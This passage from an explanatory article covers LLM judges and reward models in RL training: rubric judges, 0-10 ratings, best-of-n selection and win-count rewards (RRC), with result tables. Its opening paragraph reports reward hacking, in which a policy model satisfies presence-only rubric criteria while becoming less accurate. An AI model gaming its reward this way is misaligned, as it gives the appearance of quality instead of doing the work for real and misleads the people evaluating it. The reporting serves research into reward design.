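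A stronger prompted judge helps, and a standard based on three models from different companies is less likely to share the judge's weaknesses. But a better judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubrics. Even when the policy model was trained against gpt-oss-120b, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many of the criteria checked only whether something was present. For example, if a counselling service's rubric rewarded mentions of honesty, privacy and health, the service could end up with a chatbot that lists all three without weighing them.

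### Accuracy and usefulness as a reward

Even without being hacked, a judge can be a poor reward if it gives too many responses the same score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate judgments lead to better policy models, again with rubrics in medicine and science. The researchers used two prompted judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, to train two policy models with under 2 billion parameters each. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the policy models on four test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each change to the judge's instructions. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models.

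One change was to rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. Suppose two responses to the infidelity question each meet two of three equally weighted criteria, and the first response also partly meets the third. With true-or-false verdicts, both get a reward of 0.67. If the first is instead rated 10, 10 and 4 and the second 10, 10 and 0, their rewards are 0.80 and 0.67, and the policy model can learn from the difference.

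Ratings made GPT-OSS-20B a less accurate judge by the usual measure but a slightly more useful reward. They led to better policy models in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Across those eight, the gain averaged about one point out of 100. GPT-OSS-20B's judgments were less accurate with ratings in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy, although the two accuracy figures aren't quite equivalent because a rating gets partial credit for being close.

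The other two changes had more consistent effects. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy models in 12 of 16 cases and the highest accuracy in five of eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, a mistake in the critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. Judging all the criteria in one call saved money but lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and it led to better policy models in only six of 16 comparisons. A judge's accuracy is therefore still worth measuring, but measuring it can't replace training a policy model against the judge.

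The same paper used judges to choose among responses without training the policy model. Picking the best of four raised the average score by 7.8 points over a single response, and picking the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. The policy model can't learn to exploit the judge this way, but a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the judge overrates. GPT-OSS-120B graded the results with the same rubrics, so the gains may not reflect qualities that the rubrics leave out.

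### Turning comparisons into rewards

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained scalar and generative reward models from the same Llama models on the same 40,500 human preferences in HelpSteer3. The generative models were clearly better at picking the preferred response on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the reward models to train a policy model. The generative models also learned from the annotators' written reasons, which may partly explain their higher benchmark scores.

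The reward from a generative model is usually the probability that it prefers a response to a reference response. After the model writes out its reasoning, though, this probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so it barely separates a good response from a slightly better one. In a related test with a model that judged single responses, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Wang and colleagues propose using the model only for comparisons and counting the wins. For a group of m responses, the reward for response i is

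rᵢ = α × (number of the other m − 1 responses that i beats),

where α is a constant, usually 0.1. In the other version of the method, each response competes against a fixed set of anchors, which are responses written in advance by a reference model. With invented numbers for four responses to the infidelity question, the difference looks like this:

| Response | Probability of beating the reference | Advantage from probability | Wins against the others | Advantage from wins |
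|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | +0.60 | 3 | +1.34 |
| Second | 0.98 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| Third | 0.97 | +0.55 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

Training on the probabilities mostly teaches the policy model to avoid the fourth response, while training on the wins also teaches it to prefer the first to the third.

The results below are for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy model of the same size that reasons before answering. GPT-5 judged the responses to AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat. MMLU-Redux and MATH-500 have known answers.

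| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MMLU-Redux (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability | 35.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Generative, anchors with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

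With probabilities as rewards, the generative model beat the scalar one by 2.6 points on open-ended chat but did slightly worse on both tests with known answers. Using win counts as rewards instead improved all three results. The gains on MATH-500 are particularly useful evidence because a policy model can't raise that score by matching a judge's preferences.

The extra comparisons don't explain the whole gain. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the same number of queries, the probability method reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for wins within the group and 35.8% for wins against anchors. The anchored version took 10.6 hours in total, including about an hour to produce the anchors, compared with 10.5 hours for the probability method and 8.2 for the scalar model.

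Counting wins is less attractive when several responses are equally good. If the first three responses in the example differ only in how they balance honesty against privacy, their probabilities should be almost the same, as they are. Counting wins turns the judge's slight preferences into large differences in reward. Voting adds to this effect and pushes the policy model further towards the judge's own view. If a judge prefers disclosure in 60% of its comparisons, a majority of eight votes will favour disclosure about 71% of the time, with ties split evenly.
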